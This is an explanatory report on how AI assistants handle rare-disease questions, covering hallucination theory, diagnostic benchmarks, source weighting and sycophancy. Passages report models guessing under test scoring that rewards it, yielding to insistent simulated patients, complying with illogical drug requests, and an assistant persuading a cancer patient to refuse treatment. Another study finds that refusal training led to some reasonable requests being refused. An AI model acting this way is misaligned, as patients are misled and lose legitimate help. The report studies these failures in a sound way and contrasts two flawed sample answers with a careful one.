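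The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ W − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ.

W is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements about diseases, each answering one question, such as how many exons a gene has. Two million facts appear 40 times each, making up 80 million of the statements. The other 20 million each give a fact that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. If every question has 200 plausible wrong answers and the model is perfectly calibrated, its error rate must be at least 20% − 1% − 1.5% = 17.5%.

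The guarantee gets weaker when there are fewer statements, even if the singleton rate stays at 20%:

| Statements in the text | Correction for sample size | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 17.5% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.2% |
| 10,000 | 90 points | None |

The formula therefore can't quantify the errors about a single ultra-rare disease, which may have only a few hundred statements written about it. The cause of the errors still applies, because the model can't infer an arbitrary fact that was missing from its training data.

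The errors come from facts the models have never read. Models may well remember the facts they have read once, the singletons, which only help to estimate how many facts they have never read. Kalai and Vempala linked hallucination to missing facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) restates their result that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model hallucinates at roughly the rate at which facts missing from its training text come up. The 2025 version adds questions and "I don't know" answers.

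The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, but real text isn't, so actual error rates may be higher. It also assumes that people ask about things in the same proportions as the text mentions them. A parent whose every question concerns one ultra-rare disease will run into gaps in the assistant's knowledge far more often than this assumption implies.

The proof also assumes that facts are arbitrary, which is only partly true in medicine. A model that has read that a gene makes a muscle protein can reasonably guess that a fault in the gene causes weakness. It has much less basis for guessing doses, dates or the number of exons in MED13L. One parent caught a tool getting that exon count wrong.

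### Why models guess when they could decline

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable. A program that looked up answers in a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Their bound applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. Developers then train these models further, which could teach them to decline to answer.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that training often encourages models to guess instead of saying "I don't know", because developers want high scores on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it says "I don't know" to the other 40. Guessing raises its score to 70 on average but also produces an average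 of 30 false statements. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

This explanation is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and the model then guessed less. They do reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after the second stage.

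For a patient, the scoring is plainly wrong. An invented dose can do harm, while "I don't know" at worst wastes a few minutes.

### What models recall about 10,892 diseases

*A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of what models know in this field. The researchers gave six models the name of every disease in Orphanet, 10,892 in all, and asked for its main symptoms and the genes that cause it. The models had no documents to consult. Two were commercial (GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four were free (Llama 3.3, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Phi-4). The researchers compared the answers with two databases that experts maintain, using versions from December 2024 and March 2025.

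The commercial models did fairly well on genes. Claude 3.7 found a median of 64% of the recorded genes and GPT-4o found 61%, while the free models found between 35% and 50%. All six also named many genes that the databases don't link to the disease, so a user could not assume that every gene a model listed was correct.

The models did much worse on symptoms. Groza and colleagues scored each list by dividing the number of symptoms it shared with Orphanet's list by the number that appeared in either. Orphanet lists a median of 15 symptoms for the diseases it describes. If a model also lists 15 and three match, the score is 3 ÷ 27, or 0.11. The median score was below 0.10 for every model. Counting only the symptoms that Orphanet marks as frequent hardly helped, with a median of 0.11 for Claude 3.7 and 0.09 for GPT-4o.

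This score is harsh because it gives no credit for near misses, such as answering "seizures" when the database lists a particular type of seizure. On a second measure, which gives credit for related terms, the commercial models scored about 0.55 out of 1 and the free ones about 0.40. This suggests that the models often described a disease correctly in general terms but missed the details that experts had recorded.

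Some of the symptoms counted as wrong were correct. The researchers checked by hand 130 symptoms that the commercial models had suggested in parts of the body where Orphanet listed nothing for that disease. They chose these because they expected them to be the most likely to be invented. Published case reports supported 42% of them, and another catalogue, OMIM, already listed 27%. The remaining 31% were invalid. An assistant therefore shouldn't tell a patient that a symptom isn't part of their disease just because a database omits it.

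Groza and colleagues suggest trusting a new symptom or gene more when several models propose it independently. But models that learned from the same web pages are no more independent than forum members who have read the same thread. The researchers accept that many of the shared suggestions are probably hallucinations.

Models' symptom lists matched Orphanet's no better for the more common rare diseases than for very rare ones, which seems to contradict the theory about rarely mentioned facts. Groza and colleagues conclude that a model's output depends on more than how often the web mentions something. That is probably true of symptoms, because a model can partly infer them from similar diseases.

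The comparison with prevalence doesn't refute the theory, though, because the theory is about facts that nobody can infer. Prevalence is also a poor measure of how often a disease appears in the training text, and with scores this low, a difference would be hard to detect. The same study found better matches for diseases that appear in both databases than for those in Orphanet alone, which suggests that exposure matters. Genes would be a fairer test because they are harder to guess, but the comparison covered only symptoms.

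### Diagnosing patients

A model that can list a disease's symptoms may still fail to recognise the disease in a patient. When Groza and colleagues gave the same six models the symptoms of about 8,000 real patients, the models rarely included the right disease in their first ten suggestions for more than 10% of patients. Yet a conventional diagnosis program did as well with Claude's symptom lists as with Orphanet's. Claude could therefore supply useful information about these diseases that it couldn't apply when asked for a diagnosis directly.

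In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five free models on ordinary hospital records. They searched the notes of 1,000 patients for rare diseases and had four medical students check the results, which left 145 patients. Software then extracted about 128 symptoms and other findings per patient, and each model had to name the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3, listed a correct disease for 35% of patients and put it first for 19%.

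Those figures probably understate what a model can do with a full account of the illness. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, built RareSeek-R1 by training a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on about 149,000 texts about rare diseases, a third of them patient records. They also connected it to a database of genes, symptoms and diseases. Given the full text of hospital records, RareSeek-R1 put the right disease first in 68% of cases. Given only the symptoms that software had extracted from the same records, it did so in 19%, the same as Llama 3.3 in the other study.

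Unlike a symptom list, the full records contain family history, scans and how the illness developed over time. But they can also contain genetic findings and responses to treatment, which may come close to revealing the diagnosis.

DeepRare, another specialised system, combines language models with other tools. Yang and colleagues describe its gains as modest and say it depends on extracting symptoms accurately, but they were writing about a competitor.

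The newest of these systems, *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026), instead has several general models answer separately and uses a further system trained to combine their answers. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested its diagnoses on 8,567 cases, first with what a doctor would know after one visit and then with laboratory and scan results added.

| Test | What the models received | GPT-5 put the right disease first | Specialised system put it first |
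|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 283 patients from outside hospitals | Full records | 58% | 72% (RareSeek-R1) |
| Yang and colleagues, 1,197 public cases | Curated symptom lists | 35% | 39% (RareSeek-R1) |
| Chen and colleagues, first visit | Personal details and medical history | 57% | 66% (RareLens) |
| Chen and colleagues, follow-up | The same, plus test results | 81% | 88% (RareLens) |

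The specialised systems won every comparison, but each team tested its own system. On the curated lists, the gap between RareSeek-R1 and GPT-5 is within the margin of error. Exomiser, an older program without a language model, included the right diagnosis in its first ten suggestions about as often as RareSeek-R1 on those lists (57.5% against 57.7%). It did very badly with hospital records, where software had to pick out the symptoms for it. An earlier comparison, *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* of traditional tools, ranked the older programs above language models.

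Many of the RareLens cases came from published case reports, some of which may have been in GPT-5's training data. Doctors who write up a case after solving it also tend to include the details that turned out to matter, whereas a patient typing in symptoms at home doesn't know which details those are.

GPT-5 and the other general models in the RareLens comparison date from 2025. Current models probably do better, but we can't tell from these results how much better.

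### Reopening unsolved cases

Researchers at OpenAI, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard tried a harder task, diagnosing patients whose diseases specialists had already failed to identify. They reported the results in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2026, and OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes their method. For each of 376 cases, they gave OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model a description of the patient and a filtered list of genetic variants. The model proposed an explanation with supporting evidence, and at least two team members reviewed each candidate. They counted a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory had confirmed it.

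Doctors confirmed 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases. Someone else had already made seven of these, but they were missing from the records the team had. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were new. The yield was highest among children with neurodevelopmental conditions (10 of 100) and young people with early psychosis (2 of 15), and lowest for sudden unexpected deaths (2 of 200).

ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) reported that the researchers reviewed data from 18 patients, which makes it sound as if the model solved every case.

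A yield of 4.8% is good for cases that experts had already studied, and OpenAI says similar efforts also find diagnoses in a single-digit percentage of such cases. But the researchers did not measure how much work the wrong suggestions caused, so the results don't show how often the model would mislead a family that used it without experts to check its suggestions.

The study also offers some evidence on whether a model can tell when it is wrong about a rare disease. Before turning to the unsolved cases, the team tested the model on patients with known diagnoses and asked how confident it was. Its average score was 85.6 when it was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or the answer was unknown, so the scores partly separated good answers from bad ones. But a score of 85 did not mean an 85% chance of being right, and the averages don't show how many wrong answers came with high confidence.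 The team had also used these cases to refine its instructions to the model.

### Why diagnosis results say little about advice

Kyra, one of the 18 patients, first showed muscle weakness at nine. By 13 she was using a wheelchair and a ventilator, but she wasn't diagnosed until just before she turned 28. She has a form of myofibrillar myopathy, which damages muscle fibres. Only about 60 cases of it have been published, according to a charity for the disease that ABC News cites. There is no cure, and doctors know little about how the disease develops over the long term, but Kyra told ABC News it was at least nice to have a name for her condition.

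A model that correctly identifies Kyra's disease may still have no reliable information about living with it. Identifying the disease requires matching her symptoms and genes to a described disease. Advice on which exercise does more harm than good, or how to prepare for an operation, requires facts that 60 case reports may not contain. Kyra and others with the disease may know some of these facts from experience.

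Diagnosis is also much easier to check than advice about living with a disease. A laboratory could confirm Kyra's genetic fault, but not whether she should rest after lunch. In most of these tests, a model gets credit if the right disease is anywhere in its first five or ten suggestions, because a doctor will investigate them. A patient who asks whether to take a tablet before a flight needs one answer, and may act on it without asking anybody else.

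A model could, for example, recognise Ehlers-Danlos syndromes every time and still have no basis for recommending a particular local anaesthetic, because nobody has established which one is best for people with these conditions.

Chen and colleagues also tested treatment and prognosis, which are closer to what patients ask about after a diagnosis. GPT-5's first choice of treatment was appropriate in 83% of 452 cases, and RareLens's in 90%. RareLens suggested an average of 8.7 appropriate treatments and 1.3 inappropriate ones per case. A specialist would probably spot the inappropriate ones, but a patient might not.

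These diseases also had treatments to look up. Chen and colleagues built a treatment database for RareLens that covers 1,021 diseases, about a tenth of those in Orphanet. For 371 of the 1,021, they added one or two real cases each.

The models did worst on prognosis, where they had to predict each patient's overall outcome, level of function and symptom severity. No general model got all three right for more than 28% of 3,734 patients, and RareLens did so for 34%. An assistant that uses its own prediction to correct a patient group's impression of the prognosis may therefore be no more accurate than the group.

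### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that directly measures guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health. Each question has a short, exact answer. The models can't search the web, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

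Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is then

incorrect ÷ (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted).

This formula divides the number of questions a model answered wrongly by the number it either answered wrongly or declined, so it doesn't give the share of the model's answers that are false. Suppose one model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 27 wrong and declines 33. Its rate is 27 ÷ 60, or 45%. A second model that gets 80 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 11 also has a rate of 45% (9 ÷ 20), but it has given a third as many false answers.

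The latest results come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (mid-November 2026).

| Model | Developer | Results from | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
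| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

Knowing more doesn't stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers on this test, but it guessed on well over half of the questions it could not get right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, so the company has known about the problem for some time.

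A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Such a model could still serve patients well if it searched for what it didn't know. Gemini 4 Carbon seems to combine a low rate with a lot of knowledge, since it also came first on the whole test when Artificial Analysis published its results. By then, Google had released Carbon and Argon only to selected users.

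GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% in the 2025 results, but the drop to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may not be a real improvement of that size, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the test in October. It removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected others. In the firm's overall ranking of models, the hallucination rate has a weight of 5% and the share of correct answers has a weight of 10%. This gives developers who want to rank highly some reason to make their models decline to answer more often, as Kalai and colleagues had hoped.

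None of these rates is specific to rare diseases, so the rates for those could be higher or lower. Patients seldom tell an assistant to answer only if it is confident, so it may guess more readily with them than it did in the test. With web search, it may find the answer instead of guessing.

Every question in AA-Omniscience also has a known answer, unlike some patients' questions, and this difference matters more when evidence is thin. When a model declines to answer a benchmark question, it shows that the model doesn't have the answer. But when Kyra asks how her disease will develop over the next twenty years, the right reply is often that nobody knows. A model could do well on AA-Omniscience and still fail to recognise such questions.

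## How do assistants treat what patients say when other sources disagree?

When two written sources conflict, language models tend to side with institutions over individuals, though repeating a claim or adding impressive statistics can reverse this preference. They also often give in to a user who keeps insisting. Researchers have tested this with fictional facts, common health myths and simulated patients, but none of these experiments used a real rare disease community.

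### Government first, individuals last

Testing whether a model favours one kind of source requires keeping the claim the same and changing only who makes it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) did this with invented facts about invented people, places and organisations, so the answers could not be in any model's training data. The study tested 13 publicly downloadable models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model had to choose between two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's profession. The study gave every model all 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders, because the order of the options often affects a model's choice.

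The measure compares each model with itself. The model first sees the two tables without sources, then sees them again with a different source named for each:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If that probability rises to 60% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency on that pair is 10 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over all pairs.

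All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over a claim without one. Government agencies ranked highest, then newspapers, then named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both types of individual source. Models also favoured social media accounts with more followers, while an academic title helped a named person only slightly. The ranking was consistent, but the preference was sometimes small. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, favoured government over social media by only 3.4 points.

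This ranking makes sense for the facts in the experiment, since a civil registry is probably a better source for someone's date of birth than a stranger online. But a health ministry is the wrong source on what an attack of periodic paralysis feels like, and a model that applied the same ranking to that question would favor it. Schuster and colleagues didn't ask questions of that kind. They accept that no single ranking suits every context, and that people can be more credible than the institutions that drown them out.

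In a further test, the models could also answer "Can't be answered". When neither table has a source, that is the only correct answer, yet eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%. The three OLMo-2 models gave it 1% or less. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability, 59%. Naming the sources made little difference for most models. If a patient leaflet and a case report disagreed, models like these would probably pick one when they should say that the question is open.

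### One person posting twice

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users who outnumbered it, or seemed to.

| What supported the social media claim | Average shift from the original preference | Which claim the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| The same two users, named together above one table | 6.2 points | Government |
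| One user, whose table appeared twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models responded to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people supported it. Evidence should be weighed in nearly the opposite way, since copies add no new evidence. In the fainting case, one man's story and four retellings of it might influence such a model about as much as five separate cases would. A patient registry that reported 40 cases in a single sentence might influence it much less.

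Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. After Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without repetition, and prompted it to consider credibility, the shift caused by repeated social media claims fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. They trained only this small model, using only tables. A search system could instead delete duplicates before the model reads them, but real documents rarely match word for word, and deleting similar descriptions of a symptom could remove reports from different patients.

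All 13 models are now old and most are small. They also had to answer without reasoning step by step, so a current assistant may handle repetition better.

### Impressive statistics

The way a source presents its claim can matter more than who the source is. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models on a workplace message thread in which four sources, including a senior authority and an outside institution, estimated the same number. One source disagreed with the others, and the model had to give its own estimate. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, a Qwen model and an OLMo model.

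Pradhan and Goley measured the dissenter's influence with an index:

source preference index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (dissenter's estimate − average of the other sources).

The index is 0 if the model's answer matches the other sources and 1 if it matches the dissenter. In one thread, the other sources put a company's customer retention at about 82%, and the dissenter, an analyst, put it at 49%. An answer of 55% would score (55 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82), or 0.82.

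A bare claim from the dissenter had almost no influence. When the dissenter described a plausible method, most models moved a long way towards the dissenter's estimate, even though the senior authority disagreed. Valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones, although they should have added none. For example, one dissenter reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, which should give an interval about 3.5 points wide.

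When asked to review the claim by itself, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the thread, however, the models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in fewer than a third of cases, and often endorsed the source anyway. Sonnet 4.5 called one such interval "suspicious" and then gave the analyst's figure significant weight. The impossible marketing statistic was harder to spot, and no model caught it more than 23% of the time, even when reviewing it by itself.

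Agreement between sources mattered too. Pradhan and Goley varied how many other sources agreed with the focal source and traced how the text affected the models' internal processing. Language about methods had a strong effect early in processing, but agreement among the sources then weakened that effect.

The researchers also told the models exactly which statistical checks to make, and concluded that this made the models more sceptical of all statistics, not just the flawed ones. But their figures show that some models were more selective. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's index fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Opus 4.5 also lost more trust in the impossible ones. In practice, though, nobody could write such a checklist without already knowing the error.

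The threads were about business and public health and included no patients. If the result carries over to medicine, assistants would give little weight to a post saying "lots of us faint on this" but a lot to the same claim with a described method and a confidence interval. Some of that difference is justified, because a group that has counted its cases has better evidence. But a company's polished page with impossible figures could also outweigh a patient group's honest count.

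### Doctors' notes and Reddit posts

The largest experiment on false medical claims seems at first to show that models distrust patients. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, which Omar, Sorin and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, describes how they tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. To prepare the material, doctors inserted one invented recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, picked 140 false claims from more than 760 public forum posts, and approved a set of short made-up clinical scenarios. The researchers then asked each model whether the text contained anything medically wrong.

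*Medical False Statements*, by Dennstädt, reports that models accepted false claims about 32% of the time when the wording was neutral. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts. Among the models that gave usable answers, GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% of the false claims overall. Larger models generally did better than small ones, and models with extra medical training did worse than general ones.

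The gap between notes and posts is not good evidence that models distrust forums, because the two formats contained different false claims. The Reddit posts contained rumours that had circulated for some time, such as the benefits of rectal garlic, and many web pages have probably debunked them. Nobody had debunked the recommendations in the notes, because doctors had just made them up. A model could therefore reject the posts because it recognised the myths, whoever was repeating them. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) presented the gap as an effect of the source, and Science-Based Medicine went further, wrongly stating that the researchers had put the same false claims into both formats.

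The invented claims were also harder to notice. One was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk, and another was that patients should avoid citrus before a laboratory test. Both appeared among genuine medical advice, and neither sounds as odd as the garlic. Doctors had also written or checked the clinical scenarios, yet the models accepted few of the false claims in them, so a clinical setting alone was not enough to make the models accept false claims.

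The researchers tested the effect of authority more fairly in another part of the experiment, where they changed only the wording around a claim. When the prompt mentioned that a senior clinician endorsed the claim, acceptance rose from 32% to 35%, a much smaller difference than the 37-point gap between notes and posts. The endorsement made no real difference for the Reddit claims.

Mentioning in the prompt that many people supported a claim had a larger effect in the opposite direction, reducing acceptance to about one in eight. This could matter for patient groups, whose claims are often presented that way. But every claim in the experiment was false, so rejecting more of them always looked like better judgement. The results can't show whether a model would also reject a true claim that many patients support, such as that lidocaine can fail early in people with Ehlers-Danlos syndromes.

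### How often AI search cites forums

Forum posts can affect an answer through retrieval only if the search finds them, and some assistants seldom cite any. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on 1,000 questions about health, money, law and family life, adapted from Reddit posts. Only 18 of the models' 4,932 citations (0.4%) were to Reddit. When the models could choose whether to search, GPT-4o-mini ran a search on 3.6% of questions and GPT-5 on 20%. They answered the rest from their training, which may well have included forum posts that they did not cite.

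Studies of health questions also found that AI systems cite institutions most often. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) classified 615 sources cited by ChatGPT and found that 75.7% were established institutional sources, mostly medical institutions, government bodies and encyclopedias. Forums therefore made up at most a quarter, and probably much less, because that quarter also includes commercial health sites. *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) examined answers about mental health from several AI systems. It found that government, commercial health and academic sources each supplied about 22% of the English citations, and all other sources supplied the remaining third or so.

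Google may be different. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined the AI Overviews that Google showed for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They left Reddit and Quora threads out of the comparison because they could not retrieve them properly, so their results don't include a share for forums. They mention an earlier study, outside health, in which AI Overviews used more user-generated content than ordinary search results did.

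A citation also doesn't guarantee that the source contains the claim. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that cited them, give or take about 12 points. If an AI Overview links to a patient association's leaflet, a reader still has to open the leaflet to check whether the claim is there.

Even a search tool built on forum posts can lose what patients observed. Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search tool, combines posts from across the site into one reply. Goyal and colleagues ran 10,000 questions through it three times each. The tool favoured comments with many votes, and the typical comment it used had scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread. It also favoured formal writing and instructions over personal experience. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the finished answers.

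A summary might turn "I fainted twice in my first week" into "this drug can cause fainting", which could remove the details most useful to a patient with a rare disease. It might also leave out a new observation with two votes. Reddit Answers also often answered questions from small communities with posts from larger ones. None of the 20 communities in the study was for a rare disease, but groups for rare diseases are nearly always small, so their members might get advice from people who don't have the disease.

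### Giving in to the user

Models treat a claim differently when it comes from the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whatever the evidence. One simple medical test of it is to ask a model why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand name for the same drug. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, gave five models 50 requests that treated two names for one drug as different drugs. The models could match the names almost perfectly when asked, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B with 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but still in fewer than half of cases.

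Simple instructions helped a great deal. When the prompt allowed the models to refuse and reminded them to recall what they knew about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. The researchers also trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples of refusals. GPT-4o-mini then refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, up from 12. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama3-8B with only 12. Training a model to resist users may therefore make it resist some who are right, though 20 requests are too few to measure how often.

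These were single requests to models that companies have since replaced. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in longer conversations. Both of those models were free to use in October 2026. The researchers rewrote 1,391 cases with known diagnoses as first-person accounts. Each of nine models read a case and listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without mentioning any new symptoms.

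On average, the models moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to the top of their list in 23.2% of conversations. When the wrong diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one, the rate rose to 32.1%, though it was lower for Claude Sonnet 5 (10.7%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (15.7%). Some models also accepted diseases that the researchers had invented. Gemma-3-27B did so in half of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8%, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

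When a simulated patient said that their case was rare and that doctors had dismissed them for years, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 43.0% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so least often (9.3%) and Llama-3.1-8B most often (71.1%). For simulated patients who argued in other ways, the averages were between 12.6% and 21.9%.

Manoranjan and colleagues count any move towards the patient's belief as sycophancy, because the patient gave no new clinical information. That is a little too strict for this patient. Years of failed attempts at diagnosis make common explanations less likely, since doctors usually check those first, so a doctor might reasonably consider a wider range of diseases. But this history would not justify accepting the particular disease the patient named, especially as that disease was often not rare.

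The 43.0% also covers only cases in which the patient was wrong. Doctors have dismissed many people with rare diseases for years, including the woman with a mitochondrial disease. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the simulated cases but fail her. A model should reconsider its answer when a patient offers a new symptom, a test result or a good reason, and the simulated patients offered none of these.

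When a patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. A patient who said "I'm not sure that's right" could easily mistake the new answer for the result of further thought. When patients suggested a diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna seldom accepted it but often switched to a third that neither it nor the patient had proposed. On the cases from medical licensing exams, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy when a patient pushed for a close alternative diagnosis.

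The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, and real patients may argue less persistently or less fluently than a simulated one. But other studies also find that pressure changes models' answers. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) tested 20 models on 600 five-turn conversations, some with patients demanding a treatment, and found that models often drifted towards unsafe agreement. Instructions against sycophancy helped several models but did not solve the problem. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports that models with the right medical knowledge can abandon it when pressed over several turns.

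Manoranjan and colleagues also recount a case that *The New York Times* reported. Joe Riley had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow blood cancer. In 2025 an AI assistant wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. His son contacted two researchers whose study the assistant had cited, and both contradicted the assistant. Riley still refused treatment until it was too late, and he died of the cancer. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows how a sycophantic answer can seem more authoritative by citing real research.

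### Ignoring the group and indulging the member

These findings suggest that an assistant could make two opposite mistakes with the same claim. When it searches for advice on large doses of potassium for periodic paralysis, it may miss a patient group's posts, or give them little weight because they come from individuals on a forum. But if a man with the disease tells it that he needs a large dose, and repeats that doctors have dismissed him for years, it may give in.

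The group's posts should carry more weight than the man's insistence. They might include several independent observations, such as a warning from someone harmed by a large dose. His insistence adds no evidence, because he would probably insist just as firmly if he were wrong. The assistant could get evidence from him by asking what happened the last time he took potassium.

Training a model to be more sceptical of anything patients claim would reduce sycophancy, but might also lead it to dismiss accurate reports from patient groups. Training it to give more credit to lived experience could have the reverse effect. The model has to judge the evidence in a report separately from the status of whoever wrote it and from how hard the user is pushing.

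No experiment has yet measured both mistakes with the same claim. The closest comparison is between two of the simulated patients in the study by Manoranjan and colleagues. One cited something read on a forum or website, and the other had a rare disease and a history of being dismissed. On average, the models adopted the first patient's wrong diagnosis at most 21.9% of the time, about half the rate for the second. This fits the idea that a personal appeal influences models more than citing a forum does. But the first patient also sounded anxious and the second sounded wronged, so the forum may not explain the difference.

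## What should an assistant say when patients know more than the literature?

An assistant should tell the user what patients have reported, how strong that evidence is, and what is safe to do in the meantime. Even a careful answer can fail if the user misreads it or leaves out a vital detail when asking. In experiments, changing the wording has helped only sometimes.

### One question, three answers

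Suppose a mother writes to an assistant that can search the web. Her four-year-old daughter has a genetic epilepsy with about 60 known patients and started a new seizure medicine on Monday. The mother pastes in six posts from a private Facebook group, in which parents write that the medicine made their children floppy and too sleepy to eat. She asks whether to stop it. The assistant finds two case reports of children with the disease who took the medicine. One child became floppy and sleepy in the second week and recovered on a lower dose. The other report doesn't mention any such reaction. (The disease and the reports are fictional.)

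A dismissive answer might read:

> There is no reliable evidence that this medicine causes these symptoms in children with your daughter's condition. Online groups often contain misinformation. I recommend following your doctor's advice.

A reader would take this to mean that the medicine is safe, although one of the only two published cases matches what the parents describe. A credulous answer might read:

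> You know your daughter best, and you're right to be worried. Six families have seen the same thing, so this medicine is clearly dangerous for children like her. Stop giving it and ask for a different one.

This is worse, because suddenly stopping a seizure medicine can cause severe seizures. It also assumes that the six posts came from six different families and that the medicine caused whatever followed it.

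Both answers begin by taking a side. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis, found that people became more confident when an AI confirmed their diagnosis and often changed their minds when it contradicted them, whether or not the AI was right. Most participants were under 35, so the effect may differ in older people. A better answer would begin with the child's safety:

> If she is hard to wake, is struggling to breathe, or has a seizure lasting more than five minutes, call an ambulance. If she is floppy or too sleepy to eat or drink, call her neurology team or an urgent medical line now and ask about the next dose. Please don't stop the medicine on your own, because stopping suddenly can cause dangerous seizures. How is she now, and what else does she take? The reaction may be real, but I can't tell how common it is. I found two published reports of children with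 her condition who took this medicine. One became floppy and sleepy in the second week and recovered on a lower dose. The other report doesn't mention the problem, but nobody may have looked for it. Two of the six posts seem to describe the same child, and three parents wrote after reading the first post, so I'd count them as two to five separate reports. One may be about the child in the published report. I don't know how many children took the medicine without trouble. I'd be more worried if the problem came back when a child restarted the medicine, and less worried if dozens of children had taken it without trouble or if all those who reacted were on another drug that your daughter doesn't take. You could ask her neurologist whether the medicine could interact with her others, whether the dose could be increased more slowly, and whom to call at the weekend. It would help to bring her weight,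 a list of her medicines and doses, and notes on how she has slept and eaten. If the neurologist hasn't treated this disease, you could ask them to contact a reference centre for rare epilepsies. The patient association could ask other families about their experience, and you can report a suspected reaction to the medicines regulator.

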